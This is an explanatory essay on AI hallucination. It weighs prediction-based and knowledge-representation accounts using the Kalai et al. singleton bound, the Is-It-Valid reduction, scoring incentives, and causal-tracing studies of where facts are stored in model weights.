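# Is AI hallucination a failure of prediction or of knowledge representation?

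## What a hallucination is and what each description claims

Language models are computer programs that continue text. They power chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, which answer many factual questions correctly but also produce fluent, specific statements that are false, such as an invented court case, an invented dissertation title or a wrong date of birth. Researchers call these statements hallucinations and disagree about what causes them.

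According to the prediction account, a model learns to predict text, and truth was never part of that task, so we should expect plausible falsehoods. According to the representation account, a model stores facts, and it hallucinates when it has stored a fact badly, failed to retrieve it, or failed to keep track of what it had stored. Each account covers several different claims, which makes it hard to say what would show it to be wrong.

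### How a model produces an answer

A model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. The model's weights are the numbers that determine this computation, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them.

Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, describes how training sets a model's weights. Pretraining runs through a very large body of text and adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. The penalty at each step is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to that token. It is zero if p was 1 and grows large as p approaches 0. The penalty does not depend on whether the text is true, so a false sentence counts exactly as much as a true one. Post-training then turns the resulting base model into an assistant, using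 example answers and human ratings of its output. Lin stresses that post-training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, rather than adding a removable filter to a neutral core. Once training ends, the weights stay fixed, and conversations with users do not alter them.

Software produces an answer by using the model's probabilities to pick a token, appending it to the text and repeating. If the software always picks the most likely token, the same question tends to get the same answer. If it draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, the answer can change from one try to the next. An error can therefore come from the probabilities or from the choice of token. Many products also let the model search the web, but the dispute is mostly about answers the model produces from its weights alone.

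### What counts as a hallucination

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". The plausibility requirement excludes gibberish and most spelling mistakes. The definition doesn't specify what a statement should be compared with to decide whether it is false.

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) recounts how the meaning of "hallucination" has changed. Researchers in machine translation first used the word for translations unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers in summarization then applied it to anything the source document did not support, even if it was true. The sense of "wrong about the world" came later. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that reads a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. A user asks where Holmes lives, and the model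 replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher would call that reply a hallucination, but someone testing general knowledge would mark it correct.

The usual terms for this difference are intrinsic and extrinsic. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the prompt, and an extrinsic one contradicts the world. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an intrinsic example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the research paper behind OpenAI's page. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time. The word was in the question, so the model wasn't missing a stored fact about the world. The prediction and representation accounts differ over extrinsic errors, because only those depend on what the model has stored.

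*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) instead defines an extrinsic hallucination as output inconsistent with the training data. Under this definition, a model that faithfully repeats a falsehood from its training text has made a factual error but has not hallucinated. The definition has the advantage of judging a model only on what it had access to, but it is hard to apply because outsiders can rarely inspect the training data. *HalluLens* itself uses Wikipedia as a stand-in.

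Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, count only confident errors as hallucinations, meaning false information given without appropriate qualification. "Possibly 3 July, but I'm not sure" would not be a hallucination under this definition, even if it were false. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, defend a similar definition and show that the field applies it unevenly. They audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 said that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four said their own work had done so. Two papers that report a "hallucination rate" may therefore be measuring different things. The definition also affects what would count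 as a cure, because a model could stop making confident errors by hedging where appropriate, without learning any new facts.

Liu and colleagues define hallucination as inaccurate internal world modeling that becomes visible to the user, which seems to assume the representation account. Their formal condition, however, requires only that at least one claim in the output be false according to a specified reference, such as a database or a source document, with a rule for which source takes precedence when two conflict. A program with no internal picture of the world could meet that condition. "Plausible falsehood" is the safer definition here because it leaves the cause open.

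### Three dates for one birthday

Adam Tauman Kalai is a researcher at OpenAI and the first author of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. On 11 May 2025, he and his colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for his birthday, telling it to reply with a day and month only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

The DeepSeek-V3 case is still a good example, although newer models have long surpassed it. Each answer is plausible, false and stated without a hedge, so it is a hallucination under both the broad definition and the confident-error definition. Only one of the 365 possible dates is right (ignoring leap years), and reasoning about Kalai's career would not reveal which.

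The three answers suggest that the model did not strongly favor one particular wrong date, but they are too few to show that it gave the right date a low probability. If the right date had a probability of one half and the answers were independent random draws, all three would still be wrong one time in eight.

### Two things "prediction failure" can mean

Someone who calls the birthday answers a failure of prediction may mean that the model predicts text badly and that better prediction would fix the problem. Accurate text that mentions Kalai's birthday gives the date in autumn, so a better predictor would have put its probability on that date. In *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, lecture notes from a class that Kalai taught at MIT, Horokh and Rizzo (2026) explain that a model matching an error-free training distribution perfectly would never hallucinate, but a model trained on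 finite data likely will.

Letter counting fits this reading well. DeepSeek-V3 receives "DEEPSEEK" as a few multi-letter chunks, something like D, EEP, SEE and K, which hides the individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out intermediate steps, spells the word letter by letter and counts correctly. Bad prediction would be a weaker explanation of the birthday case if the model's probabilities were about right, given what it could have learned, and it still produced false dates. Researchers call this agreement between probabilities and outcomes calibration.

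The phrase can also mean nearly the opposite, that the model predicts text well but the text is false. Suppose the training data left DeepSeek-V3 with no information about Kalai's birthday. The words "was born on" nearly always come before a date, so the sensible prediction spreads probability across all the days of the year. If the spread is even, a date drawn from it has a 364 in 365 chance of being wrong. Strictly speaking, this is not a failure, because the model was trained to predict text, not to tell the truth. Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining pushes base models toward errors of roughly this sort.

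Three different dates in three tries look like draws from such a spread, but a few hundred more tries would make a better test. If a large share of them gave the same wrong date, the model would not be behaving like a good forecaster who lacks the fact. If rewording the question reliably produced the right date, that would be even stronger evidence against this reading, because the information would have been in the weights all along and a good forecaster would have used it.

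The prediction account also does not fully explain this example. Next-token prediction explains why a base model would supply a date, but these dates came from an assistant that Kalai and colleagues had told to answer only if it knew. Lin's criticism of slogans such as "just autocomplete" applies here. The slogan is right about how base models learn, but the training objective does not fully describe the finished system. Next-token prediction alone does not explain why post-training failed to teach the assistant to say "I don't know".

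*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) defends a much stronger version of the prediction account, according to which language models cannot know anything and so have no knowledge that could fail. The experiments on stored facts do not need to settle this philosophical thesis, because they define storage by behavior, counting a fact as stored if the model can reproduce it under suitable conditions.

### Four things "knowledge failure" can mean

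The simplest possibility is that Kalai's birthday is absent from the weights. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) separates errors caused by missing knowledge from errors that a model makes despite holding the right answer. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) compares missing knowledge to an empty shelf, and stored knowledge that the model fails to retrieve to a lost key.

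A fact can appear in the training data and still be absent from the weights. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) distinguishes false memorization, where the output conflicts with facts in the training data, from false generalization to cases outside it. In *HALoGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) trace hallucinations to training text and ask whether it contained the correct fact, an incorrect one or neither. Both schemes classify errors by what the model could have learned. Training on an obituary or a personal web page that states a birthday once may leave no usable trace in the weights, so finding the right date in the data would not show that DeepSeek-V3 had stored it.

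If the model gives the right date without any hint, that counts against the claim that the knowledge is absent. Kim and colleagues ask the same question with different wordings, instructions and sampling settings, and treat the knowledge as accessible if any version produces the correct answer. They recommend about ten paraphrases, at which point the labels largely stop changing. With birthdays, however, a lucky guess can pass this test. A program that guesses blindly among 365 dates has about a 3% chance of at least one hit in ten independent tries, but about a 34% chance in 150, the number of combinations of the 30 paraphrases and five sampling settings in their fuller test. Calderon and colleagues guard against luck by asking each question eight times and requiring more than half of the gradable answers to be correct, which is a more convincing standard for birthdays.

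Perhaps the model stored the wrong date, which it might have learned from a mistaken web page or a page about another Kalai. Some errors do arise this way. Ravichander and colleagues found that when models recommend software packages that do not exist, the invented names often appear in the pretraining text. (Under Bang and colleagues' definition, a model that repeats such a name consistently with its training data is not hallucinating.) But a model that had stored a wrong date should give it repeatedly, and DeepSeek-V3 gave a different date each time, so this possibility fits the birthday case worst of the four.

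A model can also fail to recall a fact that its weights encode. Calderon and colleagues give the example of a model that answers correctly when asked which club hosted the first Oasis gig (the Boardwalk), but not when asked which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. To test whether a model has encoded a fact, they show it the original source text, cut off just before the answer, and ask it to complete the sentence or answer a direct question about it. For Kalai, the text would be a biographical page cut off right before the date. If DeepSeek-V3 regularly completed that page with the right date but still gave many different dates in answer to the plain question, the problem would be recall. That result would also weaken the good-prediction reading, because giving many different dates is poor prediction when the weights contain the right one.

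Failure on that test would count against the out-of-reach reading but would not refute it. Kim and colleagues point out that trying more wordings can reclassify an error from "inaccessible" to "accessible" but never the reverse. One reliable success shows that the fact is there, while any number of failures can only make its absence more likely.

Missing knowledge cannot explain every hallucination. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reports a test in which models chose between two scientists and separately answered questions about the two facts that decided each choice. For one Claude configuration, about 61% of the wrong choices came on items where the model had answered both factual questions correctly. Ignorance of both facts accounted for at most 5.5% of the wrong choices. These choices required the model to combine facts, which recalling a birthday does not, so the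 proportions should not be applied to Kalai's case. The results do show that a model can answer a factual question correctly and still fail to use that fact in a choice that depends on it.

The last possibility is that DeepSeek-V3 lacked the birthday and nothing inside it marked the date as missing, so it gave one despite the instruction "if you know". A person who has never heard a stranger's birthday normally notices that and says so. Yona and colleagues distinguish widening a model's knowledge boundary, the line between what it can and cannot answer correctly, from improving the model's awareness of where that boundary lies. On this reading, not having the birthday is forgivable, but the model should have said "I don't know".

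A usable internal sign of the gap would be evidence against this claim. Researchers look for such signs with probes, small classifiers trained to read information from a model's internal activity. If a probe could detect that the date was missing before the answer appeared, and the model answered anyway, then the model's internal activity reflected the gap and the fault lay in how the model used that information. The three dates already hint at such a sign, since anyone who asks three times and gets three different answers can tell that the model is uncertain. But the model produced only one date in each conversation, and the different answers don't show whether its own processing makes any use of that spread.

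Several of these readings can be true at once. A model would produce exactly what Kalai and his colleagues saw if it lacked the date, spread its probability sensibly over the calendar, and had no internal sign that the date was missing. The prediction account and the representation account would then describe the same error, and the remaining disagreement would be about which change would have prevented it.

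### Incentives as a third candidate

The incentive account attributes hallucinations to how developers score models. Most tests award a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know". A random date has a 1-in-365 chance of earning the point, so over thousands of questions a model that always guesses outscores one that abstains when it lacks the answer, and developers who optimize for those scores produce models that guess. OpenAI concedes that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations, so the account mainly explains why they persist after post-training. It is compatible with the birthday being absent, and even with the model having some internal sign of the absence. The account would be weakened if developers trained a model under scoring that penalized wrong answers more than abstentions and it still invented birthdays as often as before.

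## How learning to predict text produces falsehoods

During pretraining, a model only assigns probabilities to existing text; it does not answer questions. Whether this leads to falsehoods depends on the best available prediction when the text states a fact that the model could not have learned.

### What the loss rewards

The loss is the quantity that pretraining minimizes:

L(p̂) = the average of −log p̂(x) over texts x from the training distribution p

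Here p̂(x) is the probability the model assigns to the whole text x. It is the product of the probabilities of the text's tokens, each given the tokens before it, so −log p̂(x) is the sum of the penalties at each token.

When a birthday is absent from the training data, all 365 dates are equally likely. If the model gives each a probability of 1/365, the penalty is ln 365, or about 5.9, whichever date appears. If it instead puts 90% on 3 July and spreads the other 10% evenly over the remaining 364 days, the penalty is about 0.1 when the date is 3 July, which happens one time in 365, and about 8.2 otherwise. The average is also about 8.2. The even spread has the lowest average penalty of any way of dividing up the probability.

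Pretraining does penalize wrong guesses, although people sometimes claim otherwise. The loss penalizes misplaced confidence heavily, and in the example, a model that put all its probability on one wrong date would incur an infinite penalty. But pretraining never penalizes false statements in the model's own output, because the model generates no text at that stage. A date later sampled from the even spread is almost certainly wrong, even though no better prediction was possible.

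Assigning equal probability to every date is also calibrated, since each date is right one time in 365. But while a calibrated weather forecaster reports the probability, a text generator picks one date and states it as fact, without mentioning the 1/365 chance that it is right.

### From writing text to judging it

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues prove a general result of this kind in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, April 2026). A proof has to use the fact that pretraining produces models that fit the training distribution well, because some models never make false statements. For example, a model could always output "I don't know" or recite random sentences from an error-free training set.

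They use a reduction, which shows that one problem is at least as hard as another. Here, generating valid text is at least as hard as judging whether a given text is valid.

They start with a finite set of plausible texts and divide it into valid texts, V, and errors, E. They assume that the training distribution, p, contains no errors, which favors the model because false training text would probably lead to more errors. The model's error rate, err, is the probability that it generates a text in E.

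Next they set up a test called Is-It-Valid. Half the items are valid texts drawn from p, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random from E. The task is to label each item as valid or an error.

Any language model can take this test. Look up the probability p̂(x) that the model gives to the item, and label the item valid if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. (A model that spread all its probability evenly over the errors would give each of them exactly 1/|E|.) The share of items that this procedure labels wrongly is err_iiv. The theorem is

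err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. For birthdays it is about 1/364, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. Let T be the set of texts that the model gives a probability above 1/|E|. Then δ is |p̂(T) − p(T)|, the gap between how often the model generates a text in T and how often such a text appears in the training distribution. A small δ is a weak form of calibration, because the two frequencies have to be close at only one threshold.

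For example, suppose the texts are statements of the form "A was born on date D" about 100 people, each equally likely to come up, whose birthdays the model has never seen. There are 100 valid statements and 36,400 errors. A model that spreads its probability evenly gives each statement 1/36,500, which is just below the threshold of 1/36,400. The procedure therefore labels every statement an error. This is right for all the errors and wrong for all the valid statements, so err_iiv is 1/2. No statement is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The lower bound on err is therefore 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%, and the true error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

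### Why the bound holds

The procedure can go wrong by accepting an error or by rejecting a valid text.

Suppose the procedure accepts an error. The test picks that error with probability 1/(2|E|), so accepting it adds 1/(2|E|) to err_iiv. But the procedure accepts a text only if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and all of an error's probability counts toward err. Accepted errors therefore add at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

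The remaining texts, those at or below the threshold, form a set B. The procedure rejects all of them, including the valid ones. Valid texts from B make up p(B)/2 of the test, so doubling their contribution to err_iiv gives p(B). The model's probability of generating something in B differs from p(B) by δ. Very little of that probability, at most |V|/|E|, can belong to valid texts, because there are at most |V| of them and each gets at most 1/|E|. The rest, at least p(B) − δ − |V|/|E|, must belong to errors. Adding the two cases gives the theorem.

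The theorem is useful only if δ is small, and Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes it small. If we multiply the probability of every text in T by a factor s and then rescale so that the total is 1 again, the slope of the loss at s = 1 has size δ. So if δ were not zero, changing s slightly would lower the loss, and training would not yet have reached a minimum. The argument assumes that the model is flexible enough to make roughly this adjustment, which seems safe for a large network.

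Horokh and Rizzo check the bound against models that avoid all errors by predicting text badly. A model that always outputs "I don't know" gives every other valid statement a probability of zero, so it misjudges nearly all of them and 2·err_iiv is close to 1. But it produces "I don't know" far more often than the training text does, so δ is also close to 1, and the bound falls to about zero. A model that only recites its training sample misjudges the valid statements outside the sample, but δ grows by the same amount, which again keeps the bound near zero.

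### Counting facts that appear once

err_iiv is hard to measure directly for a real model, but for arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues replace it with something that can be counted. They call facts arbitrary if the right answer to each question is a random draw, unrelated to the answers to other questions. Birthdays are close to this, since knowing a thousand of them doesn't help predict another.

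The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions whose answer appears exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples, N. With a probability of at least 99%, any learning method satisfies

err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where m is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, or 364 for birthdays. In the paper's example, 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, so a base model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday facts.

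The phrase "20% of birthday facts" is slightly loose, because the singleton rate counts mentions rather than people. Suppose that, of 1,000 sentences stating a birthday, 800 give Einstein's and the other 200 each give a different person's. The singleton rate is then 20%, even though 200 of the 201 people appear only once. The error rate is also weighted by how often each question comes up. The correction terms take about one percentage point off the 20% with a billion training examples, and about 12 points with a million.

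Alan Turing devised the method that links facts seen once to facts never seen, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. If we remove one of the 1,000 birthday sentences at random, there is a 20% chance that it was a singleton, in which case the remaining 999 don't mention that person. A new sentence from the same source relates to the sample in almost the same way as the removed sentence relates to the other 999, so about 20% of new sentences should be about someone who isn't in the sample. Statisticians call this share the missing mass.

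The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* connects the missing mass to err_iiv by treating the answer to a question that never appeared in training as if it were drawn after training had finished. This is valid because training cannot depend on that answer. On those questions, the judging procedure therefore does no better, on average, than a coin flip.

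The singletons in this result indicate how many people are missing from the training data, and models do not necessarily get the singletons themselves wrong. The supplement also describes a learner that nearly attains the bound and memorizes every answer in its training data, including those that appear only once. For a person not in that data, it outputs "I don't know" as often as the training distribution does for that question, and otherwise picks a date at random. It is perfectly calibrated, but its error rate is still about equal to the singleton rate, and all of its errors concern people missing from the data.

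This is the best argument for the prediction account, in the sense that good prediction itself produces false text. A learner with perfect memory still hallucinates, so faulty storage can't be the cause. Adding "I don't know" to the training text would not be enough, because the learner would copy how often other people abstain, and that rate is unrelated to which facts were in its training data. Real networks may also lose facts that appeared once in training, which would add errors beyond the minimum.

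For country capitals, which appear many times, the singleton rate is near zero and the bound implies nothing. Models rarely get them wrong.

### Testing the singleton bound

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) first tested the relationship in bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. They trained the models on samples of 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year, and varied how often records repeated. They counted a generated record as a hallucination if it was not in the true set. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, which allows the hallucination rate to stay below the share of facts seen once without violating the bound.

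The trend matches the theory's prediction, but a bigram model can produce false records for another reason. After the genre "drama", it may pick the year of any drama in the data, because it no longer has access to the film's title. This error comes from the model's short context and can occur even when no facts are missing. Data with more distinct records gives the model more chances to mix records in this way, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of short context from that of missing facts. Miao and Kearns report that models with longer context hallucinate less, but that the overall trend stays the same.

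They also fine-tuned four small transformers, the type of network behind current chatbots, on 10,000 invented biographies. Again, the models hallucinated less when fewer facts appeared only once in the training data. They then deliberately miscalibrated the models by repeating a small share of the training examples. When 5% of the examples appeared ten times each in the last third of training, the hallucination rate of T5-Small, one of the four models, fell by about 40%. Its error rate on direct questions stayed roughly level, whereas with ordinary training it kept falling. The repetition reduced false statements because the model put more of its probability on facts it had learned well, but it also prevented some further learning.

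The 40% figure may not be typical. In two GPT-2 models, which are built more like today's chatbots, the same late repetition increased hallucinations, and early repetition reduced them by only 8–10%. Kalai and Vempala reviewed the paper, which tested their theory.

*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports a rerun of the bigram experiment in which repetition lowered hallucination only modestly and unevenly. Adding random noise to protect the privacy of training data steadily raised hallucination. Both interventions disturb calibration, so miscalibration allows a lower hallucination rate but doesn't guarantee one.

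Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) tested the theory on a much larger model in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with public weights, to name a material's chemical formula from its properties. They varied the share of training examples whose combination of elements appeared only once. On materials held out from the same database, a higher share led to more false formulas, as the theory predicts. It also led to more correct formulas that the model had not seen in this training, which should almost never occur under the original theory.

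### What the proofs of unavoidability assume

The singleton bound grew out of a 2024 theorem by Kalai and Vempala, which people often cite as proof that hallucination is unavoidable. According to Uzunoglu and colleagues, the theorem assumes that each document contains one statement, that the training data contains nothing false, that false statements vastly outnumber true ones, and that every statement missing from the training data is equally likely to be true.

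Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, use the last two assumptions to show that a model can avoid hallucinating only by never producing a statement that was not in its training data. Suppose there are at most K true statements, and U is the set of statements that the training data lacks. If all statements in U are equally likely to be true, each is true with a probability of at most K/|U|, which is tiny. So a model that gives any probability to even one unseen statement almost certainly gives some probability to a falsehood. The proof does not depend on whether the model is calibrated.

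That description fits birthdays reasonably well but fits arithmetic poorly. Uzunoglu and colleagues give the example 2.345754 < 8.754, which may never have appeared in any training text but follows from the rules for comparing numbers. They point out that the original assumptions leave hardly any probability for statements that are both new and true, which would mean that no learner could discover anything. Yet in 2026 frontier models contributed to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra.

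Their revised theory adds a "frontier" of unseen statements that the training data makes plausible but neither confirms nor rules out. If each statement on the frontier has an even chance of being true, a model that produces them should make about one discovery per hallucination. Better odds would improve the ratio, but as long as the data leaves the statements uncertain, some of them will be false.

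Other proofs rely on different conditions. Some, which Kalai and colleagues discuss in their 2025 paper, show that for many classes of languages, a model that generalizes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to cover the full range of valid output. Others concern questions whose answers are too hard to compute, such as a request to decrypt a securely encrypted message, though "I don't know" is still a valid answer.

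Kalai and colleagues reject the general claim that hallucination is inevitable. As a counterexample, they describe a program that answers a fixed list of questions, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate. It would also be a terrible model of human text, with a large δ, but a finished assistant doesn't have to be a good one. OpenAI found that on multiple-choice questions, the GPT-4 base model was well calibrated and the model after reinforcement learning was less so. Santosh Vempala, who proved the bound with Kalai and colleagues, said in a 2025 talk that post-training could in principle eliminate hallucination. The theorem therefore explains errors in base models. If an assistant still makes them, post-training must have left them in place, which Kalai and colleagues blame on scoring that rewards guessing.

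### When the model is a poor fit

The general bound holds whatever makes err_iiv high. One cause is missing facts. Another is what Kalai and colleagues call poor models, where either no setting of the weights can express the right rule or training did not find one that does.

For the first kind, opt is the lowest error rate on the Is-It-Valid test that a given type of model can achieve as a judge, with any choice of weights and threshold. Then err is at least 2·opt, minus the same two corrections as before, so more data will not help if opt is large.

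Their clearest example is the trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two and was dominant in the 1980s and 1990s. The sentences "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" should end with "her mind" and "his mind". A trigram model predicts the next word from only "out of", so it must treat the two openings alike. If each opening comes up half the time, the model is wrong at least half the time, however much text it trains on.

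Their modern example is letter counting, which is difficult for models because they process text as tokens. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) shows that this problem has shrunk considerably. The six models it tested answered letter-counting questions correctly 80.3% of the time with reasoning turned off and 99.3% with it set high. Two Claude models made no mistakes in either setting, so models can overcome this difficulty even without writing out their reasoning.

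Language models have been notorious for inventing citations, and missing data is a weak explanation for these errors. Authors publicize their work, so a typical paper appears on a personal page, in a CV, on a publication server and in other papers' reference lists. The singleton rate for citations should therefore be low, and the bound should force few errors. The bound is only a minimum, so a higher error rate doesn't contradict it. Kalai and colleagues suggest that poor representation could be the cause, observing that a neural network stores publication titles less reliably than a database would.

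So a paper that readers usually take as the main statement of the prediction account also contains a version of the representation account. Under its theorem, anything that makes a model bad at judging whether statements are true also makes it produce false ones, so the choice between the two accounts has to rest on evidence from particular cases. A perfect memory would not help a model give a birthday that was never in its training data. But when a model gets wrong a title that appeared there fifty times, the failure lies in what it kept or could retrieve, since a good predictor would have used the title.

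Only the citations involve stored facts. Letter counting concerns the form in which a model receives its input, which the representation account is not about. The explanation of the citations is also tentative, because Kalai and colleagues did not count how often the works in question appear in training data. Many obscure papers may be singletons after all.

### Is predicting one word at a time to blame?

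In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination arises because a model fits the distribution of its training text, not because it produces one word at a time. A popular explanation blames word-by-word production because a model that has produced "Adam Kalai was born on" has to continue with a date, even if it has not learned the right one. But people also speak one word at a time. Any probability distribution over whole texts also fixes the probability of each next word, so producing one word at a time is just a way of drawing from that distribution. The proof uses only the probabilities of complete texts, so it would apply equally to a system that produced a whole paragraph at once.

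The argument is right about the theorem, though it sets computation aside, and the authors acknowledge that a particular architecture can add errors. It also makes the prediction account more precise. The important point is that training rewards matching the text, whereas the slogan "it only predicts the next word" emphasizes "next word".

Earlier experiments had already shown that learning to match text can make a model less accurate when the correct answer is an unlikely string of words. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tasks in which the input fully determines the answer, so how common the answer is should not matter. The models had to swap each article with the word before it, turning "items the around room the" into "the items around the room", and to translate sentences from Pig Latin. Both models translated more accurately when the correct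 output was a more probable sentence. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13% of the time when it was an unlikely string of words.

Unlike the missing birthday, these errors are failures of prediction in the plain sense, because the prompt contained all the information needed and a perfect predictor would have made none of them. The pattern suggests that when a model processes its input unreliably, what it has learned about ordinary text pulls the output toward something people commonly write, which makes the falsehood plausible. Despite the paper's title, this pull need not come from predicting words in order. A system trained on whole texts at once would also learn that ordinary sentences are more common than scrambled ones.

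The effect weakened in later models but did not disappear at first. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024), by the same researchers, tested o1, OpenAI's first model trained specifically to reason. The model did much better than its predecessors on many of the tasks but showed the same qualitative pattern. All of these models are now old, and the letter-counting results suggest that newer ones may no longer have the problem on tasks this simple.

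A model's accuracy depends on how common the task is, as well as how common the answer is. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) cites work by Prabhakar and colleagues on ciphers that shift every letter by a fixed number of places. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B did well on shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are common in online text, and worse on other shifts, although the procedure is the same. *Strategy-Induct* tried prompts that spell out a strategy for the task, and these helped more on the rare shifts. The models evidently already had some of the ability but had not been using it.

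## How facts get into a model's weights, and which do not

GPT-2 XL, a 2019 OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters (weights), correctly completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". The prompt doesn't contain the answer, so it must come from the weights.

### Looking up the Space Needle

A transformer turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers (48 in GPT-2 XL). Each layer adds two things to every token's vector. Attention adds information copied from earlier tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that works on one token at a time, adds information computed from that token's vector alone. After the top layer, the model turns the last token's vector into probabilities for the next token. Here the last token is "downtown", so information tied to "Space Needle" has to reach that token's vector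 by the top layer.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed causal tracing to find where a model stores facts. They run the model three times. In the first run, it processes a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" normally, and they save every intermediate vector. In the second, they add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" before the first layer, which usually stops the model from predicting "Seattle". In the third, they add the noise again but restore one saved vector, at one token and one layer. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, the restored vector carried information that the answer depends on.

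Over 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only an MLP's contribution at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers take in a subject and output memorized properties of it. They conjectured that any one of these MLPs could hold any fact, and tested this by editing a single MLP, for example to associate the Space Needle with Paris.

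*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) shows how the answer gets from the subject to the end of the prompt. In its main example, the prompt "Beats Music is owned by" should continue with "Apple". First, the early MLPs add many related properties to the subject's vector. For "Iron Man", the vector pointed to tokens such as "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". In the upper layers, close to half of the 50 tokens a subject's vector pointed to most strongly also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about that subject. Switching off ten consecutive early MLPs cut this share by about 88%, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%.

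Next, information about the relation ("owned by") reaches the last token. Attention in the upper layers then extracts the matching property from the subject's enriched vector. The right answer ranked about 1,000th on average among some 50,000 tokens in that vector, and extraction moved it to first. Geva and colleagues saw this kind of extraction in 68% of their GPT-2 queries. When they blocked the last token from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. They studied only questions that the models answered correctly, so their results don't show what happens when there is no answer to extract.

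### What newer work has revised

Work on newer models supports the general outline, but not the idea that each fact is stored in one place. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 2,000 facts that each model got right. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they let only some layers process Merkel's name and fed the others vectors from the same sentence about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it didn't need those other layers to process Merkel's name.

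Hochman and colleagues looked for sets of layers that could produce the answer, but would lose it if any one layer were removed. These sets averaged about five layers in Llama and seven in Qwen, and the layers were often not consecutive. The subject's vector was usually ready early, on average by about layer 5 of 32 in Llama and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen. In about 80% of cases, a second, deeper set of layers could also produce the answer. They don't know whether the models use these second sets in normal operation.

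The parts of the network that hold facts also seem to vary. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that early MLPs play the main role in GPT models, but attention holds more of the factual associations in Qwen models. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) shows that a one-layer transformer can keep a subject's properties overlaid on one another in its embedding, the token's vector before the first layer. The MLP then stores no particular facts and only selects the kind of property being asked about. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) is closer to the older picture, describing an internal feature for Michael Jordan whose outgoing weights encode the facts about him.

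These disagreements matter a lot for editing facts, but less for explaining what causes hallucinations. In all of these descriptions, the weights link a subject to specific properties that the prompt doesn't mention.

### Training on invented people

When a model trained on the internet correctly answers a question about someone's birthday, it's hard to tell whether it extracted the date from a biography or had already seen the question. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by inventing 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city. They trained small models from scratch on biographies of all of them, fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half of the people, and tested them on questions about the other half.

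When each person had one six-sentence biography, with the sentences in a fixed order, the models could reproduce the biographies almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. A larger model trained on each biography 1,350 times did no better. When each person had five biographies with different wording and sentence order, accuracy rose to 96.6%.

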